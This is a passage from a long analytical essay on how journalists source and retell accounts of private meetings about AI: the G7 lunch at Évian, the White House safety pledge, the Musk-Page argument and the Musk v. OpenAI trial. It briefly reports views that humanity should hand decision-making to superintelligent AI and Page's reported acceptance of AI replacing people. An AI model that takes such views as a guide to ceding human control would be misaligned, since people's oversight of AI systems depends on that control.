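Macron's comments may be compatible with Mensch's account, though they seem to contradict it. The Associated Press reported that when a journalist asked whether France and others had requested access to Anthropic's models, Macron said he had made a forceful plea for the United States not to keep cutting-edge AI to itself. He did not specify whether he did so at the lunch or in a private conversation. Even at the lunch, he could have argued for access in general without naming Anthropic, which would fit Mensch's phrase "head-on" well.

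A careful summary would therefore be that the guests discussed access to American AI but, according to one of them, did not directly confront the suspension. "The G7 ignored the Anthropic ban" and "Macron confronted Trump over Anthropic at lunch" both go beyond the reporting.

### One speech, several reports

Altman's remarks appear in more of the Évian stories than anybody else's. The reason is simple. OpenAI gave them out.

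The news agency AFP's story, which Malaysia's The Star published as *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026), openly attributes its quotations from Altman to "excerpts of his remarks released by the company". CNBC credited an OpenAI briefing. The Associated Press wrote that Altman said the words "in his lunch speech", which is presumably true, but did not explain how a reporter outside the room knew. Axios described some of the same material as "closed-door remarks".

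Three of these stories report Altman's call for an "international forum for discussion" with identical wording for a whole sentence, including a list of the forum's tasks. Guests rarely remember a sentence that long word for word, so the reporters were almost certainly working from the same text rather than confirming the call separately.

Repeated reports add confidence only if their sources are independent. Suppose a source gets a certain kind of detail wrong one time in five. If three independent sources describe it, the chance that all three are wrong is 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5, or 1 in 125. If three outlets repeat the same source, the chance is still 1 in 5. Real sources fall somewhere in between, since two guests who discussed the lunch on the way to the airport, for example, are no longer fully independent.

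Readers usually can't tell how many unnamed sources different outlets share. POLITICO had five and CNBC had three, so together they had between five and eight different people. Someone who leaves a summit wanting the public to know about a proposal may well call more than one newsroom, and each will honestly attribute its report to people with knowledge of the talks.

None of this makes Altman's quotations doubtful, since OpenAI was the best source for what its chief executive meant to say and he had no reason to hide it. But the briefing does distort the picture by giving one of about a dozen executives far more space than the others. Altman's lines were short, dramatic and ready to print, such as "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine". Amodei's company declined to comment, and most of what the public knows about his speech comes from one unnamed person's paraphrase. OpenAI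 also chose which excerpts to release, and it had no obligation to include any clumsy answer Altman may have given.

### How accurate the quotations are

Quotation marks are supposed to enclose a speaker's exact words, but reporters often get those words wrong, even at public events. The linguist Adrienne Lehrer compared newspaper quotations with recordings in *Between Quotation Marks* (1989) and found that reporters often changed the wording but seldom the meaning. For *Accuracy Matters* (2005), Maier surveyed people cited in 14 American newspapers, who found errors in 61 percent of the local news and feature stories. That figure includes errors other than misquotations, and people who appear in a story may count an unwelcome emphasis as a mistake. It still suggests that a reporter's presence in the room does not guarantee accuracy. A quotation from a closed meeting usually depends on a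 guest's memory as well.

Macron's press conference at Évian was public, and the French embassy in London published an English translation, which allows a small check on POLITICO's quotations. In the embassy's version, the challenge "concerns frontier models". POLITICO quoted him as saying, "The challenge before us is a frontier model." Anthropic's models were being widely discussed that week, so the singular could make a reader think he meant one of them. The embassy's version also describes a planned platform for "a number of democracies", while POLITICO's says "a couple of democracies", which sounds like two. Macron was speaking French, so these look like differences of translation, and the embassy may have tidied up his sentences. Both versions convey the same general meaning, but an argument that depended on the phrase "a couple" would rest on a translator's choice.

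Short quotations can mislead in a different way. In the full remark, reported by Axios, Lehane told reporters that countries and companies were coalescing around a forum where democracies could "ultimately see if there's a way to establish" some kind of safety standards. POLITICO quoted only the word "coalescing" and described this as happening among those in the room "to develop such a forum". The shorter version is accurately quoted and fully attributed, but it omits Lehane's warning that the forum might not produce any standards.

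Reporters can reduce these problems by quoting less. If a source remembers the point of a remark but not the wording, a paraphrase is more honest than a quotation, even though it makes a duller story. CNBC seems to have paraphrased Amodei's speech, since The Next Web gives CNBC's account of his proposals without quotation marks.

### A public pledge and a private dispute

Three months later, on 29 September 2026, Trump and the Speaker of the House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, invited about two dozen chief executives to lunch at the White House. This time there was a document, in which the companies agreed to voluntary safety standards that include independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining access where they should not (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, Associated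 Press, 2026) reports that the executives stood around Trump outside the West Wing afterwards while he praised their "tremendous self-policing".

The Wall Street Journal then reported that the group was less united than it looked. According to Stan's (2026) summary, *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*, people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and other technology leaders had questioned Amodei about his public warnings. Amodei replied that it was important to be honest. A longer summary on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *黄仁勋等科技领袖私下游说Anthropic CEO 质疑AI警告过于极端* (2026), adds that the executives asked why he spoke in such extreme terms. Some of the Journal's sources said the conversation took place in the Roosevelt Room, where a smaller group of executives and White House aides was settling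 the wording of the principles.

The pledge and the dispute are compatible, because people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still sign a voluntary statement in favour of audits, just as they could sign the Puerto Rico letter. Amodei told reporters outside that day that "the technology has very real risks", so the reported reply is what one would expect from him. That makes the story plausible, but it is weaker confirmation than it seems, because anyone who had read his interviews could have guessed his answer.

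The location matters for judging the sources. Two dozen chief executives could have described the lunch in the East Room, but only a few people could have overheard a conversation in the Roosevelt Room. If the sources were among those few, they were unusually close to the event, but also more likely to have taken part in the argument. Someone on Huang's side might want the public to know that Amodei's peers thought he was exaggerating, and someone on Amodei's side might want it known that he stood firm. The newspaper's version includes both the challenge and the answer, so it would have suited either side.

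The sources also described a milder exchange during the lunch itself. When Amodei raised concerns about safety, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that the best way to address them was for the whole industry to put the principles into practice. Zuckerberg had a stake in this answer, since *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that he proposed the accord at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites one "source familiar" who traces the idea to that dinner. Only Zuckerberg, the person he was talking to, or somebody they told could know when he first had the idea, so this source is probably well informed but not neutral.

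Some of the disagreement was visible without any leak. Stan reported that Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign, which anyone could discover by comparing the guests with the signatories. The comparison doesn't show why they didn't sign. They may have objected to the text, or their lawyers may have wanted another week. But the missing signatures are firmer evidence than an anonymous account of an argument, and they matter more because the two companies have made no promise.

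The first AI Insight Forum in the US Senate also combined public unity with private argument. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, invited Zuckerberg, Altman, Elon Musk and others to a session with senators on 13 September 2023 and kept the press out. Afterwards he told reporters that everyone had raised their hand when he asked whether the government should have a role in regulating AI. The Washington Post learned from people familiar with the session that Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, had told attendees that his organisation got Meta's Llama 2 model to explain how to make a biological weapon. Zuckerberg had replied that people could find such information on the internet.

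Schumer's show of hands was a real count, which most hosts don't provide. But his question was so broad that people who wanted a licensing agency and people who wanted a few voluntary standards could both raise their hands. The exchange about Llama 2 was more informative because it was about whether a company should be free to release a model that anyone can modify, which legislators would have to decide. Schumer had no reason to mention that exchange, and without the anonymous sources the public would have heard only about the show of hands.

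### What a denial settles

People who appear in these stories sometimes reject them, and readers then have to work out which part they reject. On 25 November 2026, Axios reported an argument among AI leaders about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. According to the report, some Anthropic employees think humanity will do this and in many cases should. The article also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about handing life-critical decisions to AI.

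Newsweek reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Axios and Amodei can both be right, because they are mostly talking about different people. Axios made a claim about the opinions of some employees, and Amodei was responding to a suggestion about his own. He is the best authority on what he believes, but his statement is not evidence of what his staff say to each other, and the chief executive of a large company could not know what every employee thinks.

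His distinction between governing and driving is relevant to one part of the article, its use of his earlier remarks. A self-driving car makes life-critical decisions every minute, and someone who approves of that need not want an AI to run a country. Readers can judge this part by looking up the remarks in context, but they can't check the claims about the employees, because what the employees said and how many of them there were are not public.

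Anthropic also said that it trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. This is relevant to what Claude will do, but it doesn't contradict the report either, because employees could train a model to accept human control today and still believe that people should give up some of it later.

A denial would be stronger evidence if it addressed the specific claim and came from someone who could know. For example, if Anthropic had asked its staff the question in an anonymous survey and published the answers, the dispute would be nearly settled. A denial of a stronger claim than the one the reporter made doesn't rebut the original. The newspaper's statement "We stand by our story" also adds little, because it means the editors still trust their sources, as they presumably did when they published it.

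## Books and court evidence about private meetings years later

When a newspaper stands by its story about a closed meeting, readers may wait years for more evidence. An author may interview the participants again, or a lawsuit may force them to hand over emails and answer questions under oath. By then they have often changed jobs or fallen out, and feel freer to talk. They have also had years to forget what happened and to settle on the version they prefer.

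Three private conversations that Elon Musk had in 2015 later became well known. He argued about AI with Google co-founder Larry Page at a party, had dinner with Sam Altman and several AI researchers at a hotel, and attended a meeting at his rocket factory about the safety of the Google-owned AI company DeepMind. OpenAI was founded at the end of that year. Reporters and biographers have described all three conversations, and in 2026 Musk told a jury about his argument with Page.

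### How an author reconstructs a scene

An author usually starts with interviews and goes back to the same people several times, because each new source raises questions for the earlier ones. According to the podcast Unsupervised Learning, Sebastian Mallaby worked for three years on *The Infinity Machine*, his biography of DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, and interviewed Hassabis for more than 30 hours in the back of a pub. Walter Isaacson asked to watch Elon Musk at work more closely than any biographer had watched anybody. He told Apple News that he also required that Musk not read the book in advance, so Musk could not remove unflattering material or correct errors such as a wrong date.

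Documents are better than interviews for numbers and sequences. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of the rivalry over AI, draws on interviews with more than 80 people. In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and two of his students auctioned their services to technology companies. Microsoft dropped out when the price passed $30 million, came back at $37 million and dropped out again, and Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million. Few people could recall such a sequence 11 years later, but the reporters cite documents that detail the auction.

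Conversations seldom leave such documents. In about 2012, Hassabis visited Musk's company SpaceX and talked with him over lunch in the canteen. In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract from Isaacson's biography of Musk, Musk explains that people on Mars might survive a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis tells him to add AI to the list, and Musk says nothing for almost a minute. In the version by Metz and colleagues, Musk wants to escape overpopulation and other dangers. Hassabis replies that the plan will work as long as superintelligent machines don't follow people to Mars, which leaves Musk speechless.

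Both texts quote Hassabis elsewhere, so the story probably came from him each time. The two versions appeared within three months of each other. They agree on the point of the exchange but differ on Musk's reasons and on what Hassabis said. Any length given for the silence is presumably an estimate.

American book publishers seldom check facts themselves, so careful authors hire a fact-checker to call the sources and go through the claims. This works well for details such as job titles and hotel names. But if the only source for a line of dialogue is the man who spoke it, the checker can confirm only that he still tells the story that way.

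Many books' source notes list the people interviewed for each chapter without connecting them to particular sentences, and magazine extracts usually drop the notes. Melanie Mitchell was unusually precise about Douglas Hofstadter's talk at Google, explaining in a note that most of his quoted words came from a later interview.

Without a note on sourcing, readers have to rely on punctuation to tell whether reported speech is verbatim. Metz and colleagues give Musk's side of the argument with Page as "If that happens, Mr. Musk said, we're doomed." The article puts no quotation marks around Musk's words, so the reporters are vouching only for the gist. Isaacson puts quotation marks around Musk's replies to Page, which is a stronger claim about a conversation that, as far as anyone has reported, nobody recorded.

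Even an author who is present may work under restrictions. In March 2023 Musk asked Isaacson to leave his phone indoors while they talked on a patio in Austin, because somebody could use it to listen in. Musk agreed only afterwards that the book could include what he had said about AI. Isaacson quotes him at length from that conversation but does not say whether he took notes.

### Four accounts of an argument

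Musk and Page had been friends for more than a decade when they argued at a party in Napa Valley, California, about whether it would matter if machines replaced people. Page accused Musk of prejudice in favour of his own species. The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), was a guest, and his book *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) contains the earliest of the four accounts below. Musk gave his own account at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, and Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes several sentences of it.

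| Account | Date of the argument | Place | Witnesses | The insult | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, 2017 | 18 July 2015 | By the pool at a party in Napa Valley | A growing circle of bystanders | "specieist" | The author was at the party |
| Isaacson, 2023 | Musk's 2013 birthday party | Napa Valley | None mentioned | "specist" | Not stated |
| Metz and colleagues, 2023 | July 2015, first night of a three-day birthday party | By a fire pit next to a pool in Napa Valley | Some of the 30 or more guests | "specieist" | Over 80 interviews, including two people who were at the party |
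| Musk's testimony, 2026, in Dawn | Not given | Not given | None mentioned | "speciesist" | Musk's memory, under oath |

The dates are a bigger problem than the spellings, which matter little because a listener cannot hear them and the usual word, "speciesist", is awkward to say. Reporters at the trial spelled the word differently after hearing the same witness.

Tegmark's date deserves the most weight because he published it two years after the party, while the others waited at least eight, and because he describes his own evening in detail. He and Page talked about their children, and Tegmark recommended a book called *The Day My Butt Went Psycho*. Page ordered it on the spot, so a dated receipt may still exist.

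Metz and colleagues agree on the month and year, and add that Musk was celebrating his 44th birthday, which was indeed in 2015. They do not name the two guests they interviewed, so readers cannot tell how far the newspaper's account is independent of *Life 3.0*, which had been on sale for six years and has the same unusual spelling of the insult. There is also a small mismatch between the two accounts. If the argument took place on Saturday 18 July 2015, and on the first night of the three-day party, the party ran until Monday. That is possible, but one of the accounts may have the wrong night.

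Isaacson may have the wrong year, or there may have been two arguments. He writes that Musk raised the dangers of AI "almost obsessively" when Musk stayed at Page's house, and Page could have used the same insult more than once. Courthouse News reported that Musk became most animated in court when he recounted his "conversations" with Page, in the plural. Tegmark's account is good evidence of an argument in 2015, but it does not rule out an earlier one.

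The year matters because Isaacson uses the argument to explain Musk's response to Google's purchase of DeepMind. He writes that Musk was "therefore dismayed" to hear at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy the company, and that Musk tried to arrange money to stop the sale. Google announced the purchase in January 2014, so if the argument took place in July 2015, it cannot have caused that response.

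### What Page said about human extinction

All the accounts have Page defending digital life and Musk objecting. They differ on how far Page went.

In Tegmark's version, Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome was almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free. He mainly worried that "AI paranoia" would delay this future or lead to a military takeover of AI. Musk kept asking Page why he was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. In the account by Metz and colleagues, Page predicted that humans would merge with machines and that different kinds of intelligence would compete for resources, with the best one winning. In Isaacson's account, Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people in intelligence or even consciousness.

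Musk gave the jury a harsher account. According to Dawn, he testified that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page said "that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". This is the only one of the four accounts in which Page plainly approves of human extinction, and it comes from Musk, who was arguing with him. In Tegmark's account, Page predicts that what AI does will turn out well, but he doesn't say what he would think if it didn't.

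Page may have said both things, on the same night or on different ones. Musk may also be remembering a conclusion he drew from Page's argument as something Page said. This error is common in studies of memory for conversation, and the nearly 11 years between the party and the trial left plenty of time for it. If Musk combined several late-night talks into one exchange, his testimony could still represent Page's general attitude fairly well.

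Tegmark is not a neutral witness either. FLI received $10 million from Musk in 2015, and Tegmark uses Page in the book as the leading example of what he calls "digital utopianism". Because the scene introduces a school of thought, it probably makes Page sound more systematic than he was at a party after cocktails. But Tegmark calls Page's case passionate and eloquent, and he had no obvious reason to make it milder than it was.

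Accounts differ even on what Page meant by calling Musk a "speciesist". Tegmark explains the word as an accusation of prejudice, of treating some forms of life as inferior because they are made of silicon instead of carbon. Musk testified that Page called him a speciesist "because I care about humans more than AI", which most jurors would have taken as a compliment.

Musk also comes off better in the direct quotations. Isaacson quotes him answering "Well, yes, I am pro-human", followed by a blunter line about liking humanity, and paraphrases nearly everything Page says. Isaacson gives no source for the exchange, but Fortune (2023) reported that Musk had explained the disagreement to him. That may account for the imbalance, because people retelling an argument tend to remember their own best reply.

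The accounts also differ on what ended the friendship. Metz and colleagues write that the two men stopped speaking soon after the party, and that Musk later called the insult "the last straw". Musk testified that Page never spoke to him again after he recruited Ilya Sutskever, a leading Google researcher, to OpenAI. Both may be true, since the insult would explain why Musk lost patience and the hiring why Page did. But losing a star employee to a rival is a much more ordinary, if less dramatic, reason to fall out than a dispute over the fate of humanity.

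A writer can safely report that Page called Musk a speciesist, because an eyewitness published it long before Musk had a stake in a lawsuit. The claim that Page would accept human extinction needs the attribution "Musk testified."

### The dinner before OpenAI

Metz and colleagues report that a few weeks after the party, Musk had dinner at the Rosewood hotel with several researchers and Altman, who then ran a startup incubator. The hotel is in Menlo Park, but Isaacson describes "a small dinner in Palo Alto", the next town. The difference matters little, but the hotel's name is more specific and easier to confirm.

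A more important difference between the accounts is what they say the dinner decided. Isaacson writes that Musk and Altman "decided to co-found" a nonprofit laboratory there, whereas Metz and colleagues write only that the dinner led to OpenAI's creation later in the year. A founding dinner makes a better scene than one conversation in a series, and both men could sincerely remember it as the moment they made up their minds. Isaacson does not mention the researchers, who would have been useful witnesses to whether anyone decided anything that evening.

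Isaacson also reports that the diners discussed whether the world would be safer with a few AI systems controlled by large corporations or with many independent ones, and concluded that many competing systems would keep each other in check. Musk and Altman argued much the same in public when they launched OpenAI that December. This makes the account plausible, but it also makes the memory harder to trust, because a person who has repeated an argument to journalists for months may easily come to believe that everyone at the dinner had already accepted it.

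In this passage Isaacson quotes only Musk, who says they wanted something like Linux, the free operating system, "not controlled by any one person or corporation". By 2023 Musk was accusing OpenAI of having become the kind of company it was meant to counter, so he had a reason to remember openness as the whole point of the dinner. Isaacson's readers can't tell whether any of the researchers remembered a long argument about openness instead.

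### DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX

When DeepMind's founders agreed to sell to Google, they insisted that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee their most advanced technology. Metz and colleagues date the board's first meeting to 14 August 2015. They cite three people familiar with the meeting for its setting, a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX, with a window that looked out on the rocket factory. A date that exact probably comes from a calendar or an email. It is 27 days after Tegmark's date for the party, which fits their account that Musk and Page met again "a month or so" after their quarrel.

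Isaacson doesn't date the meeting but says that Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman were among those present. He calls it the council's "first and only" meeting and reports that Musk thought the council was worthless. He continues, "So Musk began hosting his own series of dinner discussions", and then describes a meeting between Musk and President Obama in May 2015. This order suggests that the SpaceX meeting took place before May. If it took place in August, Musk met Obama three months before the disappointing council meeting that supposedly led him to do so.

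Isaacson seems to place both the argument and the board meeting too early. In each case the earlier date makes a disappointment with Page appear to explain what Musk did next, first his attempt to stop the sale of DeepMind and then his campaign for AI safety. Isaacson may not have meant the passage as a strict chronology, and an editor can easily lose a date when cutting a long book down to a magazine extract. But "so" and "therefore" are claims about cause, and writers often add them when reconstructing events, sometimes perhaps without an interview or document to support them.

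Mallaby describes the same meeting from Hassabis's side. In a passage quoted in a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong, he writes that Musk and Hoffman came at DeepMind's invitation, listened to its plans and then "used what they had heard to double-cross" Hassabis when OpenAI began. Hoffman later sat on OpenAI's board.

Each biographer reports his own subject's grievance. Musk felt that the board was a sham, and Hassabis felt that Musk had abused his place on it. Both could be right, because someone can find a meeting pointless as a safeguard and still learn a lot about a competitor from it. The two passages contain very little about safety. Isaacson gives Musk's opinion of the board but not the discussion that led to it, and Mallaby's passage mentions DeepMind's plans without describing them.

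Hassabis was complaining about how his guests used the information. The Chatham House Rule would not have prevented that use, and DeepMind would have needed a non-disclosure agreement to do so.

### What the lawsuit revealed

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. He had given it $38 million in its early years. A lawsuit like this can produce evidence that a biographer can't demand, because each side has to hand over relevant emails, messages and notes, and lawyers can question the other side's witnesses under oath.

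According to pretrial evidence reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk and Altman formed their alliance in 2015, when they agreed to develop AI more safely than Google and Facebook would. In emails filed in the case, Altman asked Musk on 25 May 2015 whether Altman's incubator, Y Combinator, should start a large AI project, saying it would be better if somebody other than Google developed the technology first. Musk answered that it was probably worth a conversation. On 24 June Altman sent him an outline for a laboratory, and Musk agreed with it.

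Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because Page called him a speciesist, and Fortune (2026) described him as attributing the company's whole story to that insult. But if Page first used the word on 18 July, he did so more than three weeks after Musk had approved the outline. In that case, the insult may have made Musk more determined or more willing to pay, but it cannot have given him the idea. His testimony fits the dates only if Page had insulted him earlier, perhaps in 2013, the year Isaacson gives. That year suits Musk's explanation better, but the evidence for it is weaker.

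The two men already had a plan to discuss when they sat down, so the dinner was also not quite the beginning that Isaacson describes. They may still have made the final decision there, or persuaded the first researchers to join. The May and June emails predate the dinner, so they cannot show what anyone said at it.

Musk had agreed to the outline of a rival laboratory seven weeks before he heard DeepMind's plans at the board meeting. This supports Hassabis's feeling that Musk should not have been there. It weakens the suggestion that the meeting gave Musk the idea for OpenAI, though he may still have learned things there that helped.

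The emails are better evidence than later interviews of what Musk and Altman were planning, because neither man knew in June 2015 that Musk would one day sue Altman. But they are short, and Musk replied in May by suggesting a conversation, which left no transcript. They also do not establish what Page said by the pool or whether he said it more than once.

### How the case ended

The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, a jury of nine decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury was advisory and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day. She said a substantial amount of evidence supported the verdict, according to The Decoder (2026).

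The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit. They made no finding on whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust or on what was said at any private meeting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also did not decide the claim that Microsoft had helped in a breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire its employees for a rival business.

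Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Musk is right that the jury did not decide the merits, but it did not accept his account of them either. It is therefore wrong to say that "a jury rejected Musk's version of OpenAI's founding" or that "the trial confirmed that Page's insult led to OpenAI."

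### What lawyers leave out, and what an oath adds

A trial record is also selective, but two opposing sides choose what goes into it. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers used private texts and emails to portray Musk as power-hungry and as an early supporter of a for-profit company. Musk's lawyers quoted private notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in 2017, and OpenAI complained that the quotes were taken out of context. Each side could respond by quoting the material more fully, which people described in a biography can rarely do before publication.

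Musk's claims concerned a charity's money and who had profited from it, so lawyers on both sides cared far more about the negotiations of 2017 and 2018 than about what researchers thought of AI risk in 2015. Either side's files could contain an email with a strong objection to OpenAI's founding theory of safety, but the lawyers had little reason to show it to the jury if it helped neither case.

The story about Page helped Musk. If OpenAI began with an insult to humanity, its founders acted out of fear for the species, and turning it into a business looks like a betrayal. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that, under questioning from his own lawyer, Musk argued that people who want to make money from AI must not control it, or it could kill everyone. He later acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is for-profit.

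Axios called the anecdote "oft-told", and Musk told it early in his testimony, during a part that The Ringer (2026) compared to a live reading of a Wikipedia page. Like Musk, John Dean testified under oath, and he too remembered best what he had rehearsed. The threat of a perjury charge discourages witnesses from lying, but it doesn't help them remember a sentence they heard in 2015. Testifying under oath may even make them sound more certain, because lawyers and jurors dislike "I don't remember".

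Altman's testimony has the same weakness. He told the jury that OpenAI's co-founders believed no single person should control artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks), and that Musk's departure in 2018 had raised morale. In Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, he recalls feeling frustrated that Musk's proposals for dividing the shares did not reflect the other founders' work. This all suited his defence. A message from the time could support or contradict his account of the proposals, but his frustration would be harder to check unless he had told somebody about it.

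Part of the story was public before the trial. Metz and colleagues, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported in 2023 that Musk tried to take control of OpenAI in late 2017 and combine it with his car company, Tesla. Isaacson also wrote that Musk wanted to make it part of Tesla. At the trial, Altman described the struggle for control under oath and under his own name. His testimony may add less to the evidence than it appears to, because outsiders cannot tell whether the newspaper's four anonymous sources included people who later testified.

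Cross-examination is the best test a courtroom has, but lawyers use it only on the points they want to win. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, challenged Musk over a 2018 term sheet, which outlines a proposed deal. Savitt suggested that Musk's trial answers about what he had read in it differed from his earlier sworn testimony. The difference mattered because it affected when Musk could be said to have known about OpenAI's plans, and so whether he had sued in time. The deadline did not depend on whether Page had been talking about extinction or only about evolution.

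## How an account changes as other outlets repeat it

Most people who read about a closed meeting see a rewrite, an aggregator's summary or a social media headline rather than the first report. Whoever wrote it had usually read the first report but spoken to nobody who attended. These versions add no evidence about the meeting, but comparing them with the original shows which details tend to change and how much the changes matter.

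### How the New Orleans meeting moved back two years

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) put "New Orleans, Jan 26-28, 2026" at the top of its Pro-Human AI Declaration, and the website Keep The Future Human gives the same dates. FLI hosted the meeting, so it presumably had the dates right. Nguyen's article in The Verge placed the meeting "in early January", about three weeks too early. The error was in the article from the start. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that signed the declaration, reposted Nguyen's opening paragraphs on 4 March, the day the declaration came out, and they contain the same phrase.

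Nguyen did not give a year, since anyone reading in March 2026 would know which January the article meant. Rewriters who wanted a full date had to add the year themselves. Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026) added the right one. The Daily Perspective's *Strange Bedfellows* (2026), also published on 4 March, dated the meeting to "the first days of January 2025". Its byline credits an "AI editorial persona", and language models learn from text that may be a year or more old, which could explain the mistake. A rewrite on a site called FIAI Security has "this January" in the main text but "January 2024" in the summary at the top.

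Getting the year wrong obscures why the meeting was held and how quickly the declaration followed. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's chief executive, told The Verge that the declaration responded to a new situation, in which the Trump administration's deregulation had made AI companies even more powerful. Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, so a meeting in the first days of that month could not have been a reaction to anything his new administration did. The error also lengthens the time between the meeting and the declaration from five weeks to 14 months, which makes it look as if the coalition had trouble agreeing. The number of guests stayed at about 90 in all these versions, probably because Nguyen had stated it and other outlets did not have to infer it.

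Later versions are not always worse. AI Productivity's *Pro-Human AI Declaration Unites Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Against AI Monopolies* (2026) came out the following week and gives the right month and year. It also describes the New Orleans meeting as a ratification meeting held after several drafting sessions. That is much closer to Hardin's press release for FLI than to The Verge's account, so the writer had probably seen something from the host.

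### Guests, signatories and quotations

Rewrites of the New Orleans story also confused the declaration's signatories with the meeting's attendees. According to FIAI Security, the gathering "brought together" Randi Weingarten, Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader. Nguyen reported that Weingarten could not get to New Orleans, and mentioned Bannon and Nader only as signatories. A host that keeps its guest list private will find this kind of error hard to correct. If FLI denied that one person was there and then declined to comment on the next, readers would take its silence as confirmation.

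The Daily Perspective also seems to have combined the signatories of two documents. It reported more than 700 names, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. FLI's press release of the same day named 11 individuals "and over 100 others", and neither man was among the 11. FLI lists both as initial signatories of a separate statement calling for a ban on superintelligence.

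Some rewrites contain quotations that are missing from the article they retell. Intelligibberish quotes Aguirre as saying, "The organizers wanted to show that AI safety concerns belong to everyone", a sentence that is in neither Nguyen's article nor the press release. Aguirre may have said it somewhere else, but it sounds like a writer's paraphrase with quotation marks added, because he runs the organisation that held the meeting and would more naturally have said "we wanted". A reader who knows that FLI kept the meeting private might value such a quotation as rare evidence of the organisers' thinking, even though Aguirre may never have said it.

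### "Canada said yes"

CNBC reported only that, according to two unnamed people, Mark Carney had agreed at the G7 lunch in Évian that the United States could lead a coalition on AI rules. The Next Web's article repeats the claim and its sourcing, but its headline ends "and Canada said yes".

The headline presents one man's remark over lunch as a country's decision. "Could lead" may have meant only that the United States was capable of leading, or that Carney would not object, but "yes" suggests that Canada accepted a proposal. The headline also leaves out the unnamed sources. Further down, the article states that the lunch produced no binding commitments, which a reader of the headline would not expect.

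ICT Business' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group* keeps CNBC's cautious "could lead" but leaves out the two anonymous people the claim depended on, so it presents Carney's agreement as fact. In the sentence before, it credits an OpenAI briefing for the claim that Sam Altman proposed an international forum, which nobody had reason to doubt.

Accounts of Altman's position also changed. In The Next Web's account, he proposed a forum without putting any country in charge. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) lists OpenAI's chief executive among those who called for the US-led coalition. The Bridge Chronicle's *Anthropic, Google DeepMind CEOs Call for US-Led AI Alliance at G7 Summit* says Altman "backed" the other two executives' proposal. The story is bigger if all three leading American AI developers want the coalition, but this version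 hides the difference between Altman's proposal and the other two executives', which a government would need to know about.

The Bridge Chronicle also opens with the executives "speaking at the G7 Summit". This is true, but someone who reads only that opening will picture a public speech and may look for a recording. The opening omits the phrase "closed-door", which CNBC's account included and which explains why there is no recording.

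An aggregator can add details too. *CEOs of Anthropic and Google DeepMind Call for U.S.-Led AI Coalition*, a summary from Ground News, which groups articles on the same event, reports that Carney likened Altman's forum to an existing financial body. The Next Web's article does not mention this. The detail may well be correct, and Carney may even have said it in public, but the summary does not indicate which article it came from. It also states that the Trump administration "disabled" Anthropic's newest models worldwide, but Anthropic switched them off itself to comply with the export controls.

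Other reporting supports part of this story. Axios reported on the day of the lunch that Trump and his officials had discussed a US-led effort to coordinate AI standards. But the claim that Carney agreed still comes only from CNBC's two sources, however many sites repeat it.

### Headlines about the White House dispute

After the White House lunch in September 2026, several outlets retold a Wall Street Journal story in which Jensen Huang and other executives asked Dario Amodei about his warnings. Stan's article for The Next Web links to the original, whose web address contains the words "privately questioned". The American edition of the Korean newspaper Herald Economy ran a more combative headline. The table includes two versions from The Next Web because its page has one title for readers and another for social media links. The Chinese and Korean phrases are translated.

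| Where the wording appeared | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal, in the web address | "privately questioned" | |
| The Next Web, at the top of the article | "questioned", followed by "WSJ reports" | No longer private |
| The Next Web, in the title for social media | "questioned" | No longer credited to the Journal |
| 凤凰网 | "privately lobbied", as well as "questioned" | Suggests that they wanted him to do something |
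| Herald Economy | "war of words" | Two sides, with Zuckerberg on Huang's |

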